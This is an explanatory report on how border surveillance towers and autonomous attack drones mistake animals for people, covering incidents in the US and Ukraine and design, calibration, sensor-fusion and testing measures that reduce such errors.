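Surveillance on the US border involves much the same compromise between false alarms and missed targets, but with cattle instead of birds. Since 2018, border agents have increasingly relied on towers whose software filters out animals before an agent looks at the picture. In Ukraine, soldiers have mistaken pigs for people and corrected the error by looking again, but both sides have also tested drones that attack without anyone looking. When people check targets less often, they are less likely to notice that the software has labelled an animal as a person.

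### How a tower finds a cow

A tower's radar searches first because a camera with a long lens has a narrow field of view. Axios' *U.S. deploys AI in "virtual border wall"* (2023) describes radars that scan for miles in every direction. A lens that covers one degree would have to point in 360 directions to cover the full circle. In trials near San Diego, Customs and Border Protection tested a compact Echodyne radar as the main component for detecting objects and directing the camera, according to iHLS's *AI Applications Enhance HLS Capabilities*.

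A cow is large and moves, so the radar will presumably direct the camera to it, and the software then has to recognise it from the picture. Even if the software correctly labels it an animal, the camera can't look elsewhere while it is pointed at the cow. Operators can also exclude whole areas, such as homes on private ranches, but this stops alarms for people there as well as animals, much as inhibiting a ground sensor did.

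The United States plans to increase its surveillance towers from 830 to 2,300 by 2034, according to a July 2026 federal audit cited by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital civil liberties. *Trump’s $46 billion ‘smart wall’ with Mexico bets on AI and scale* (Santana, 2026) reports that Congress has required the border agency to buy only autonomous towers.

### Software trained on local terrain

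General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), which built about 200 of the existing towers, offers software trained to recognise what passes a tower in a particular landscape. In Defense One's *AI-enabled watch towers set to proliferate along the border*, GDIT vice president Mike Wagner lists the labels as a cow, a person, a person with a long rifle, and a person with a backpack that may hold contraband. The training material comes from what has crossed the border over the past 10 or 20 years. PureTech Systems, a Phoenix company, makes the software, which uses camera and radar data, according to Government Technology's *Authorities Deploy AI Surveillance Towers Near San Diego*.

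This training should reduce errors because the software can choose "cow" instead of "person", and because footage from the same desert reduces distribution shift. But GDIT's new towers can be moved and carry better sensors than the old ones, so both the landscape and the image can differ from the training footage. Pictures of cattle may also do little to help the software recognise a peccary or a stray dog.

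Recognising a rifle takes much more detail than noticing a person. Santana gives a range of roughly 8 miles for fixed towers. If a tower's camera is 1,920 pixels wide and its lens covers one degree, each pixel covers about 12 centimetres at that distance. A person's shoulders would span about four pixels, half of what the Johnson criteria require for telling a person from an animal, and a rifle would be thinner than one pixel. At one mile, the shoulders would span about 34 pixels and the rifle perhaps three. The lens is an assumption, but the camera can probably tell cows from people over only part of the distance at which the tower can detect them.

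### No independent error rate

Nobody seems to have published an independent measurement of how often the towers confuse people with animals. The best-known figure is Anduril's own 2020 claim of 97%. FedScoop's *DHS moves forward on autonomous surveillance towers at the border* quotes the border agency's commissioner, Rodney Scott, who told lawmakers in April 2026 that four vendors had passed an "autonomy test" and that outside validators and agents took part. The agency does not appear to have released the scores, the pass mark or the number of animals in the test.

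Outside assessments and internal memos cover the effectiveness and reliability of surveillance technology, but not how many alerts came from cows. Defense One cites a 2020 study by the research organisation RAND, which found that towers in some places made it harder for agents to catch people, because people went out of their way to avoid the towers. Internal Border Patrol memos showed that more than 30% of camera towers were out of order in 2024. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the Border Patrol in 2017 for failing to assess whether its surveillance technology improved security, and TechRadar's *US border surveillance towers face significant operational failures* reports little progress since.

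Outsiders can't easily count the errors. According to The Border Chronicle's *Hidden in Plain Sight*, a tower in Arizona turned its camera towards reporters who approached it, and the border agency later denied a records request for that day's footage. The Marshall Project's *How AI Surveillance Tech is Creeping From the Southern Border* (2026) explains that the Department of Homeland Security does not treat the towers as a "rights-impacting" use of AI because they only detect. That description fits a tower that reports movement better than one that labels a hiker's backpack as possible contraband.

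The missing error rate matters more now that fewer people cross. By the administration's numbers, crossings are at a 50-year low, while cattle and deer are presumably no rarer. This lowers the share of alerts that are correct, even if the software stays the same.

Missed people are harder to count than false alarms. GDIT's new towers analyse pictures on site, so they no longer need to send full-quality video to human monitors. If the software labels a cow as a person, an agent receives the alert and can correct it, but a person labelled as a cow may trigger no alert and go unnoticed. *The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance* (O'Donnell and Guo, 2026) describes a man who walked through the New Mexico desert in April 2024 within range of three towers, which should have led to alerts and a response. Broken equipment, hills that block the view, a shortage of agents or a wrong label can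 each cause such a failure, and without published records there is no way to tell how often each does.

### Pigs in the street and a goat on the seventh floor

People made the best-known misidentifications of animals in the war in Ukraine. 112.ua's *Animals on the Frontline Trigger False Alarms, Disrupting Ukrainian Intelligence Operations* relays accounts from soldiers of Artan, a unit of Ukrainian military intelligence. A combat medic with the call sign "Haryachiy" recalled that one night soldiers on watch spotted a heat signature and said five or six people were approaching. They called in a drone to check, and its crew reported five domestic pigs running down the street.

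The soldiers counted roughly the right number but misidentified the species. This mistake is plausible with a thermal image, which can show separate warm spots clearly long before it shows their shapes. The drone flight corrected the error by giving the soldiers another view before they acted. It also occupied a drone and its crew, and the soldiers complained that such alarms waste resources.

Another soldier, "Tin", described a goat that had got into a building and gave off a heat signature from the seventh floor. The location probably made the signature more misleading, since a warm body that high in a building is usually a person. Neither soldier mentioned software or an attack on the animals. Both stories are recollections without a date or place, so they illustrate how the error happens but not how often.

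In Euromaidan Press' *Russia sends animals onto battlefield to distract Ukrainian troops*, a senior sergeant with the call sign "Soldat" says that Russian forces sometimes release animals near Ukrainian positions, then advance from another direction while the defenders work out what is moving. He serves in a drone platoon of Khartia, a brigade of Ukraine's National Guard, and was speaking to the Ukrainian military channel Army TV. The claim comes from a single soldier on one side of the war. Livestock also wander through abandoned villages, and a drone crew would struggle to tell a released animal from a stray.

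If the claim is true, this trick differs from the North Vietnamese one of driving animals past seismic sensors, because it can work just by making the defenders spend time identifying the animal, even if they never mistake it for a soldier. The trick would be less useful against software that labelled animals quickly and correctly, and more useful if the software labelled them as people.

### Last-mile autonomy and self-targeting

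In last-mile autonomy, an operator finds and marks a target on the drone's video, and software steers the drone for the final seconds. This is meant to keep the drone on course when jamming cuts the radio link, which often happens close to the target. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* reports that both Russia and Ukraine now use this method routinely.

AI guidance took some time to work. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, published in early 2024, found that it had made no measurable difference after more than four months at the front. The words "target locked" had disappeared from videos of Russia's Lancet drones, and analysts took this as a sign that Russia had switched the feature off. A year later, CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study based on interviews with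 Ukrainian officers and manufacturers, reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry announced that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year.

With this method, an animal becomes a target mainly through operator error. If the operator mistakes a pig for a soldier and marks it, the software follows the pig, because it tracks whatever the operator marked. The tracker can also switch from one object to a similar-looking one passing close by, such as from a soldier to a dog. The operator may notice either error over the video link in time to stop the attack, but cannot intervene once jamming has cut the link.

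The operator of a self-targeting drone instead sends it towards an area, where its software searches for anything that matches a category from its training. Such a drone fits the International Committee of the Red Cross's definition of an autonomous weapon, whose user does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the exact time and place of the strike. The two kinds of drone can have the same body, camera and computer and differ only in their software, which is one difficulty in the treaty talks on autonomous weapons.

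### The Zaporizhzhia strike of 6 July 2026

On 6 July 2026, about six small Russian drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, 14 kilometres from the front line. None was transmitting radio signals. One failed to clear an apartment building, hit the wall and exploded near people sheltering there. A 19-year-old student, Tetiana Bubynets, and two men aged 41 and 48 died. According to the OECD record of the incident, the drone hit the petrol station, but according to the more detailed accounts, it missed.

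Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises what Ukrainian officials and drone experts told New York Times reporters investigating the strike. An operator programmed the drone to fly towards the petrol station. Terrain images stored on a small onboard computer helped it stay on course, and near the end its software chose a target from the camera image. The kinds of target it could choose probably included propane tanks. The Czech television news channel ČT24 reports that the training covered several kinds of civilian target, including fuel tanks and petrol stations. Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have since propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*.

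The evidence that the drones chose their own targets is good but incomplete. They had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, so no pilot could have steered them by radio. They could still have flown to fixed points, however, using their Nvidia Jetson Orin computers only for navigation. The strongest evidence is the code, which listed the kinds of objects the drones had learned to attack. Ukrainian investigators could read it because the Russians had not encrypted it.

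So far, the public description of that code comes from Ukrainian officials and experts, who belong to one side of the war. Two other drones from the attack failed to explode. Reporters photographed their computers, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the New York Times article.

The drone hit a building on the way to its target, so the deaths do not seem to have resulted from a labelling error. The case shows the danger of sending an armed drone into a city without a pilot, but it is not evidence of how well the drone's software distinguished objects.

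### If the category were "person"

A drone trained to find propane tanks would rarely target an animal, because the two look nothing alike, though it might kill a dog that happened to be near a tank. If the drone were trained to find people instead, animals would probably become a common cause of false positives, for the same reasons that they set off perimeter alarms.

The drone would also have little time to tell a person from an animal. With a camera 1,920 pixels wide that covers 60 degrees, a person's shoulders span fewer than two pixels at 500 metres, and a dog looks much the same. The shoulders reach the Johnson threshold of eight pixels at about 100 metres, a distance that a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers in under four seconds. If the software picks a target before then, it is classifying a warm spot with hardly any shape, and the closer view helps only if the software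 checks the classification again during the approach.

Training data would matter as well. CSIS found that Ukrainian companies train small models on small datasets so that the models can run on cheap chips. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, describes the Zaporizhzhia drone as a tool trained in virtual reality to follow specific objects, according to Interia's *Pierwszy taki atak w Ukrainie?*. If developers trained a "person" model in the same way, its response to a goat could depend on whether the simulation included goats.

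Where animals far outnumber people, as they might around an abandoned farming village, even a small error rate would lead to many wrong attacks. If there were 100 animals for every person and each drone attacked the first thing it labelled "person", about three in four drones would attack an animal, given the error rates from the earlier border example. At the border, the same figures would mean wasted trips for agents, who could recognise an animal when they arrived. An attack drone has usually destroyed itself, the animal and anyone nearby before the mistake can be recognised.

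Even without animals, a "person" category would be unsafe because it covers every civilian in the area. Some drones may already search for people. *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident collection, describes the V2U as finding targets without a communication link and attacking groups of people, including at markets. The entry is an AI-generated summary of news reports, so it is a reason to investigate but does not prove what the software was searching for.

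Ukraine may have tested an even broader category. In June 2026, Kokhanovskyy, a senior figure in the country's defence industry, described a test in which drones in "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, reportedly in mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the report as unconfirmed. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), the drones' task was to destroy anything in a given area. If that is accurate, a cow in the area would have been a valid target even if the drone had not mistaken it for a soldier.

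### No confirmed attack on an animal

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of an autonomous drone attacking an animal that its software mistook for a threat. Self-targeting drones are still few compared with human-piloted ones, so such attacks may be rare or may not have happened yet. But the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that they are rare, because such an attack could easily leave no usable record.

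A drone without a radio link sends back no video, and the explosion destroys much of what it carried. The evidence from Chasiv Yar was indirect even though the targets were people. SOFX, a military news site, reports that no footage shows the drones hitting anything, and that investigators concluded afterwards that the drones had killed "a couple of soldiers" and destroyed a truck. A dead pig in the same field would have been weak evidence of an autonomous strike, since shells, mines and piloted drones also kill animals.

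To confirm a mistaken attack, investigators would need the software's record of the label it gave the animal. Without it, they couldn't distinguish a pig that the drone labelled "person" from one that stood beside the real target. Finding an unencrypted computer in Zaporizhzhia was lucky. CSIS notes that Ukrainian developers encrypt their software so that the enemy can't copy it, which also keeps outside investigators from reading it.

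Few people would have a reason to look, either. Forensic teams and reporters examined the Zaporizhzhia drones after three civilians died, but a farm animal killed near the front is unlikely to get the same attention. The armed forces could check their own test records, but they have little to gain from publishing an embarrassing error. An admission could also be awkward in Ukraine because the country bans fully autonomous targeting of humans in the final stage of an attack, as Tom's Hardware reports. A drone that attacked a pig as a "person" would be evidence that someone had let it search for people.

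Public incident collections that depend on news reports can't fill this gap. The OECD's entries on the V2U and the Zaporizhzhia strike are AI-generated summaries of published articles, so the collection omits attacks that journalists don't report. The Artan soldiers' pigs became known only because a drone crew recognized them as pigs and a medic later told the story.

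## Design measures that reduce the errors

Researchers understand most causes of these errors, so designers can address them without waiting for a confirmed attack on an animal. They can change the training data, the threshold, the number of sensors or the rules for acting on a label. Nearly all these changes also make the system miss some real targets, and how many misses are acceptable depends on what happens after an alert.

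### Animal classes and hard negatives

In the earlier softmax example, adding an "animal" label cut a dog's "person" score from 95% to 12%. But the label can also lower a real person's score. Suppose a person crawling through grass gets raw scores of 2 for "person", −1 for "vehicle" and 2.5 for "animal". Including the "animal" label lowers the "person" score from 95% to 7.39 / (7.39 + 0.37 + 12.18), or 37%, and the system may dismiss an intruder as an animal.

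Adding a class to a detector reduces its accuracy less when the new class looks nothing like a person. Barisic Kulas and colleagues added synthetic drones to the HIT-UAV thermal images and trained one detector on the drones and the original classes. It found 99% of the drones and 88% of the people, and about 90% of its "person" labels were correct. Dogs would be harder to add, because from a height they look much more like people.

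Developers can also keep the label list unchanged and train on hard negatives, which are images that contain no target but resemble ones that do. Any detection in such an image counts as an error, so the network learns features that separate people from the things it used to confuse with them. *Moving Like a Human* (2026) describes a person tracker for small drones whose training included 640 hard-negative clips of swaying plants, shimmering water and moving shadows. The clips came from drone footage of the places where the tracker would work, and the developers used an oversensitive person detector to check that they contained no people. The developers measured false positives on 150 clips from other videos, and they credit the hard negatives with a disproportionate share of the final result. They don't list animals among the distractors, so the tracker might still follow a dog.

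*Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery* (2026) reports that recent collections of drone images commonly include birds for the same reason. It also cites studies that found that the quality of the images and labels matters more than their number.

Training a detector on too many pictures without the target can make it less accurate. *A geometric and deep learning reproducible pipeline for monitoring floating anthropogenic debris* (2025) tested this with cameras that look for rubbish in rivers. The researchers trained two detectors on sets in which 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the pictures contained no debris. About 20% worked best. Above that, the detectors missed more debris, and at 30 to 40% false positives also rose again. The best share for dogs and people could be different, but the test shows that developers have to measure it. Extra pictures without drones also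 worsened the results of the runner-up in the 2020 drone contest.

If animals are rare in the training data, developers can give each animal example more weight. The river researchers set the weights in inverse proportion to how common each class was, so in a set with 10,000 people and 100 dogs, each dog would count as much as 100 people. But weighting doesn't add variety, and a network trained on a hundred side views of one dog still learns little about how a dog looks from above. In the BIRDSAI footage, where humans were scarce, giving them more weight slightly lowered the score for humans.

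### Answering "unknown"

No label list covers every animal, so some systems check whether an object looks like anything in the training data. If it doesn't, the classifier abstains by returning "unknown" instead of a label.

One way to check is to use the classifier's raw scores. The energy score is

E = −ln(eᵃ + eᵇ + …),

with one term for each label. Familiar objects should have low energy and unfamiliar ones high energy, as *Dream-Box* (2025) explains. The two dogs that softmax could not tell apart, with raw scores of 2 and −1 and of −4 and −7, have energies of −2.05 and 3.95. An energy threshold can therefore reject the dog that resembles neither a person nor a vehicle, but it can't reject the dog that resembles a person, because a real person could have exactly the same scores.

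*Detecting Unknown Objects via Energy-based Separation for Open World Object Detection* (2026) reports that existing energy methods for object detection also confuse unknown objects with background and flag parts of known objects as unknown. A detector using such a method might therefore label a person half hidden by a bush as "unknown".

A feature-based method looks at the network's internal description of an object instead of its final scores. PLUM, the method that Lee and colleagues propose, takes 2,048 numbers that describe the inside of the box and scales them to a standard length. It then measures how far this description, z, lies from the average description μ of each known class:

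distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

The matrix Σ records how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. With a single feature, the formula reduces to ((z − μ)/σ)², where σ is the normal spread. If known horses average 10 on that feature with a spread of 2, an object that measures 16 has a distance of 9. PLUM keeps the distance to the nearest class and ranks it among the distances of known objects of similar size. A rank of 0.05 means only about 5% of those objects have a distance that large. The giraffe that a detector labelled "horse" with 96% confidence had a rank of 0.002, while a real horse had 0.92.

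The table shows how many detections each method accepted from pictures of unfamiliar objects when its threshold was set to keep 95% of the detections from ordinary pictures. The ranges cover two collections of unfamiliar objects.

| Method | Detector trained on everyday photographs | Detector trained on road scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 72–75% | 79–81% |
| Energy | 57–60% | 56–60% |
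| Plain distance to known classes | 97–98% | 57–59% |
| PLUM | 29–44% | 14–24% |

The plain distance did so badly on everyday photographs partly because of which network layer its features came from. The last layers only have to separate the known classes, so they can discard information that distinguishes a giraffe from a horse. PLUM's own distance let through 95% of the unfamiliar detections when it used features from one of those layers, compared with 37% from its usual layer.

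Comparing each object with others of similar size also helps. With one threshold for all sizes, the share of known objects wrongly flagged as unknown ranged from almost none to 20% on everyday photographs, depending on the object's size and whether the edge of the picture cut it off. On road scenes it reached 37%. Small objects were among the most affected, so a guard system that discards unknowns would hide distant people far more often than nearby ones if it used such a threshold. PLUM kept the share of wrongly flagged objects below 8% in every group.

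PLUM needs no retraining, but it still fails on objects that look very similar. Lee and colleagues show a zebra that passed as a horse. On everyday photographs, PLUM was also weakest on the smallest objects, those up to about 112 pixels across. A person or dog seen from a high-flying drone is far smaller than that.

Suppose the border tower in the earlier example used PLUM for abstention, and PLUM accepted 29 to 44% of the 30 animals labelled "person" and 95% of the correctly labelled people. False alarms would fall from 30 to between 9 and 13, and the number of people detected would fall from 9.7 to 9.2. Precision would rise from 24% to between 41 and 51%. This estimate is probably optimistic, because an animal that the software labels as a person tends to resemble one. Montoya and colleagues found that the usual benchmark measures hardly reflect how much more often such lookalikes cause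 errors.

These checks apply only to boxes that the detector has already drawn. Montoya and colleagues found that, on average, the methods correctly flagged only about 14% of the unknown objects that resembled known classes. For the least similar objects, score-based methods flagged about 3% and feature-based methods about 9%, because the detectors mostly ignored such objects. Ignoring a cow causes no false alarm, but when the detector misses a person, an "unknown" label can't correct the error. For this reason, *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) treats predicting missed pedestrians as a separate task.

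### Calibration and a threshold set by consequences

A threshold can reflect consequences only if the confidence scores are calibrated. A simple correction called temperature scaling divides the raw scores by a constant, which developers choose using labelled pictures not used in training. Dividing by 2 would reverse the doubling in the earlier example and lower the dog's "person" score from 99.8% to 95%. The label doesn't change, so the correction prevents a false alarm only if the new score falls below the threshold.

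Once a system has a calibrated probability p that an object is a real target, its designers can derive the threshold from the consequences. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. An alert has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP, and silence has an expected cost of p × C_FN. The alert is the cheaper choice when p is above

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If missing a poacher is 20 times as bad as a wasted ranger trip, p* is 1/21, and the system should alert when the probability of a poacher exceeds about 5%. For alerts right at that threshold, rangers would make 20 wasted trips for every poacher they found. If a mistaken irreversible act is 99 times as bad as a miss, p* is 99/100, and the system should require a probability of at least 99% before acting. The same thermal image can therefore justify sending a ranger but not firing a weapon.

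Scores also have to reflect the base rate at the site. At the remote fence described earlier, where 99 animals pass for every person, a displayed score of 90% meant a real probability of about 8%. That is enough to send a ranger, but far too low for an irreversible act. To reach a real probability of 99% at that fence, a classifier calibrated on equal numbers of people and animals would need a score of 99.99%, or odds of 9,801 to 1 (99 × 99). To confirm that such scores are reliable, developers would need roughly 30,000 detections at that score without an error. Hardly any project would have that much suitable footage, so a 99% rule may in practice mean that the software shouldn't act alone.

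The probability also has to refer to the condition that justifies the action. If a drone's software gives a 98% probability that an object is a person, and half the people in the area are civilians, the probability that the object is a soldier is at most about 49%, even if the 98% figure is perfectly calibrated.

The harm an error does is hard to quantify and changes with the number of alerts. The twentieth wasted trip of a night does more harm than the first if it takes the only patrol away from a real poacher. Venkat and Anjali instead set a limit on false alarms per frame and choose the lowest threshold that stays within it on validation images. Designers can match this limit to the number of alerts that guards can answer. But with a threshold set in one place, false alarms may exceed the limit elsewhere, as Venkat and Anjali's tests at new locations showed.

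Raising the threshold reduces recall most on the worst images. Few distant people would score above 99%, so a system with that threshold would miss most of them. If the action is irreversible, designers have to accept those misses or find better evidence.

### Sensor fusion

A second sensor can supply that evidence if its errors have different causes. Suppose a camera and a radar each label 10% of dogs as people and detect 95% of people. If the system raises an alert only when both report a person, and their errors are independent, it will mislabel 1% of dogs (0.1 × 0.1) but detect only about 90% of people (0.95 × 0.95).

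Two sensors' errors are rarely independent, because a distant dog is hard for both to recognise. If each sensor misidentifies 10% of dogs and the correlation between their errors is r, the share of dogs that both misidentify is 0.01 + 0.09r.

| Rule | Relation between errors | Dogs labelled "person" | People detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | Independent | 19% | 99.8% |
| Both must agree | Independent | 1% | 90% |
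| Both must agree | Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5% | 93% |
| Both must agree | Identical | 10% | 95% |

A designer who assumed independence when the correlation was 0.5 would expect 10 false alarms from 1,000 dogs and get 55.

Sensors in the same place also pick up the same disturbances, so Dao and colleagues included an interference term in their footstep model. Adding this term to the basic version raised the accuracy with all nine sensors from 78–79% to 93–96%. A term for isolated bursts of noise, such as wind, raised accuracy only to 83–89%.

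Their work also explains that simple voting, in which each sensor chooses a label and the majority wins, misses clues that appear only in the combined signals. For example, a thermal image of one warm body might coincide with footsteps in a four-legged rhythm. A classifier that receives the features from all the sensors together can learn such a combination, but it needs recordings of the same event from every sensor, which are harder to collect than separate sets of pictures and sounds.

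A bark is good evidence that a dog is present, but it doesn't rule out a person. If the system cancelled every alert that coincided with barking, anyone could walk past undetected with a barking dog on a lead. The system should lower the probability that a warm shape is a person only if the bark comes from the same direction as the shape.

Designers must also decide what happens when a sensor fails. If the system requires both sensors to agree and one breaks, it can no longer detect threats. If it instead relies on the remaining sensor, the false alarm rate in the example returns to 10% of dogs, perhaps without anyone noticing.

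### Confirmation over time

Waiting for several matching detections removes brief errors, such as those caused by a streak of rain. If a classifier mislabelled 3% of frames at random, three wrong frames in a row would occur about 27 times in a million. But when a dog sits facing the camera, a classifier that mislabels one frame will probably mislabel the next, a thirtieth of a second later.

A rough formula for the number of independent observations in n frames is

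n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where r is the correlation between any two frames. With a correlation of 0.9, thirty frames are worth about 1.1 observations, and even 300 frames would be worth no more than that. Counting the ten "person" scores of 0.6 from the earlier tracker example as 1.1 observations gives about 61% instead of 98%.

The footstep researchers avoided this error by counting the ten segments from each pass as one test. Consecutive segments overlapped by three-quarters, so each later segment added less than a second of new sound.

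Longer gaps between the frames help if the dog turns sideways in the meantime, because its body and legs become visible. A drone or a second camera can get a different view without waiting for the dog to turn. Movement can also be evidence, provided that the software learns the right kind. *Moving Like a Human* describes training on four-frame clips made from still aerial pictures, in which each person moves separately from the background, with a crude imitation of leg movement. This trains a network to detect anything that moves differently from its surroundings, which rules out most rocks but not walking dogs.

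Requiring confirmation across several frames makes a system miss more real targets when the detector finds them in only a few frames. SPOT, the anti-poaching software, would mark a large poacher about once in 20 seconds of video. If the frames were independent, it would mark the poacher at least once in 63% of 20-second clips, but a rule that required three detections would be met in only 8%.

### Human confirmation

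A person reviewing an alert can correct the software only by using information it didn't use or by interpreting the picture better. The drone crew that recognised five Ukrainian pigs, for example, had a new view of them. A reviewer who sees only a box marked "PERSON 98%" around a few warm pixels can do little except trust the number. A better display would show the original picture, earlier frames and the other sensors' readings. It could also mark the parts of the picture that led to the label. Such markings helped students spot the flaw in the wolf and husky classifier.

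A lack of time also limits the review. At the 2005 rate of sensor alerts on the southwestern border, one person handling a sector alone would have had less than a minute for each alert, including the radio call.

Reviewers are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who helped the US Army study its friendly-fire incidents of 2003, wrote in 2017 that humans are "very poor at meeting the monitoring and intervention demands" of supervising automation, as Brookings reports. He warned particularly against automating a job because a machine supposedly does it better than a person, then relying on a person to catch the machine's mistakes.

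The human crew of the Patriot battery that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 followed the computer's recommendation to fire because they believed a missile was coming for them. The British inquiry blamed the wrong label, the rules for firing and the battery's autonomous operation, among other factors. Without working identification equipment or a direct link to headquarters, the crew had little independent information to check the label against, and very little time.

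The army had also prepared its crews for the wrong base rate. It deployed the batteries to face heavy missile attacks, but friendly aircraft far outnumbered missiles. Suppose that missing a missile is five times as bad as shooting down a friendly jet, so that a crew should fire if the odds of a missile are above 1 to 5. If the crew expects one missile for every ten aircraft, the evidence need only be twice as likely to appear when the object is a missile as when it is an aircraft. At the actual ratio of nine missile attacks to 41,000 flights, it would have to be about 900 times as likely. The five-to-one ratio is invented, but under any ratio the crew would have needed far stronger evidence than its training suggested.

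The US Army later required crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. Crews may still use automatic mode against ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, and typically do. This rule might not have saved the Tornado, because the computer had labelled it an anti-radiation missile. Human review has to cover targets that the software labels as urgent threats, because otherwise a wrong label can let the system fire without review.

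In the more recent *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined a whole air campaign, the US strikes in Somalia, for Airwars, which records civilian harm. The Pentagon's Maven system reportedly arrived in Somalia in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises Airwars' counts of civilian deaths.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
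|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The remaining 19 deaths reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but with so few strikes, that rise could be due to chance.

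The figures don't show that Maven caused any of this, because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI and the rules for strikes changed at about the same time. The Intercept (2020) reported that in March 2017 President Trump removed a rule for parts of Somalia that had required near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Most of the earlier period came before that change, and all of the later period came after it. Lower-ranking commanders also gained the power to approve strikes. The study doesn't measure how often the software mislabelled anything or how carefully people reviewed its output.

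Shabibi concludes more narrowly that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm. Palantir, which builds the system, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. These counts neither support nor refute that claim, since nobody knows how many civilians would have died in the same strikes without the software.

A correct label isn't enough to prevent a mistaken attack. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The strike killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but if Barakat's account is accurate, a person wrongly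 judged it hostile in the middle of the raid.

### Limits on targets, place and time

Designers and commanders can also limit the damage from wrong labels by restricting the time and area in which a system may act. If 20 animals an hour cross an area and the software mislabels 3% of them as targets, it will make 0.6 errors an hour on average. If the system may act for only ten minutes, the average falls to 0.1 errors, or about a 10% chance of at least one. Halving the area as well would roughly halve that chance. These limits can be enforced with a clock and a map even when the classifier is wrong, although jamming can disrupt a drone's positioning.

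Limits on target type depend more on the classifier. Software allowed to attack only radars or ships would rarely attack an animal. Removing "person" from the target list prevents more errors with animals than any adjustment of its threshold could, but it also prevents the system from attacking soldiers.

Limiting a system to a smaller area or a shorter period also makes it miss more real targets, as happens when tower operators exclude ranches. With an alarm system, commanders can often reduce the number of missed targets by making the limits depend on conditions, for example by ignoring a pasture only while cattle are in it.

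A system needs a default for uncertain cases. The natural default for an alarm is to show a person the picture, because a mistake wastes only time, but a weapon should default to inaction. Suppose a system may act only when its confidence is above 99%, and its confidence is 70%. It could keep watching, ask a person or move to get a better view, but it shouldn't act just because time is running out. The same default should apply when a sensor fails or the radio link drops.

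Inaction can be harmful. The Patriot crew believed they would die if they waited, and against a real missile they would have been right. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses argues that unmanned systems can avoid part of this dilemma through what he calls "tactical patience". A machine can move closer to find out whether a threat is real, because at worst the machine is lost. This works less well when the machine is protecting people, or when it is a small attack drone that can't return. Such a drone has to come down somewhere, so its designers need a safe way to end the flight before they can make inaction the default.

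## How the errors are tested for, monitored and regulated

Designers can't know how much an "animal" label or an abstention rule helps without testing the finished system on real animals and counting its mistakes. Published tests rarely do this. Tests of SPOT, the anti-poaching software, could not show how often it mistook an animal for a person.

### Choosing the animals and conditions

Error rates can differ greatly between a cow in daylight and a dog at night, so a test plan should begin with the animals and conditions the system will meet.

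| Factor | What to include | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Species | Common local animals, plus some that are missing from the training data | A classifier may have no suitable label for them |
| Distance | Everything from the first detection to a clear view | Distant animals cover only a few pixels |
| Angle | Side, front and overhead | Legs and body shape disappear from some angles |
| Heat | Cold nights, ground still warm after sunset, summer and winter coats | Contrast with the background changes |
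| Behaviour | Walking, running, lying down, sitting upright, walking beside a person | Some postures and movements look human |

The test also needs people, including some who crouch, crawl or lead a dog, because software that never raised an alert would get a perfect score on a test that used only animals.

Testing five species at four distances, from three angles, in three heat conditions and with three behaviours produces 540 combinations. No field team could film hundreds of encounters for each, so testers must focus on the combinations that are common at the site or likely to cause errors, such as a dog sitting upright at long range.

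Testers should report the results for each species separately. Suppose a system mislabels 10% of dogs but no cattle. In a test with 285 cattle and 15 dogs, it would have a 21% chance (0.9¹⁵) of making no errors, and anyone who saw only the total could think it safe around dogs.

The test footage should come from sites and seasons the developers did not use for training. Otherwise a model can do well partly because it has learned the background. Venkat and Anjali's small detector lost nearly two-thirds of its recall when they held out whole recording sessions. Developers should also set the threshold before the test. If they adjust it afterwards to remove the false alarms they saw, the test no longer shows what would happen at a new site.

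### Encounters instead of frames

Testers should count encounters rather than frames, because software that correctly labels all 1,800 frames of a cow grazing in view for a minute has handled only one cow correctly. An encounter begins when an animal enters the area the sensor covers and ends when it leaves. Testers have to decide in advance how to count a herd. Counting forty cows that cross together as one encounter is safer than counting them as forty, because they share the same light, distance and background.

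Testers also need an independent count of the animals present, which a second camera or a human observer can provide. If they count only the animals that the system detects, the number of encounters depends on the software they are testing.

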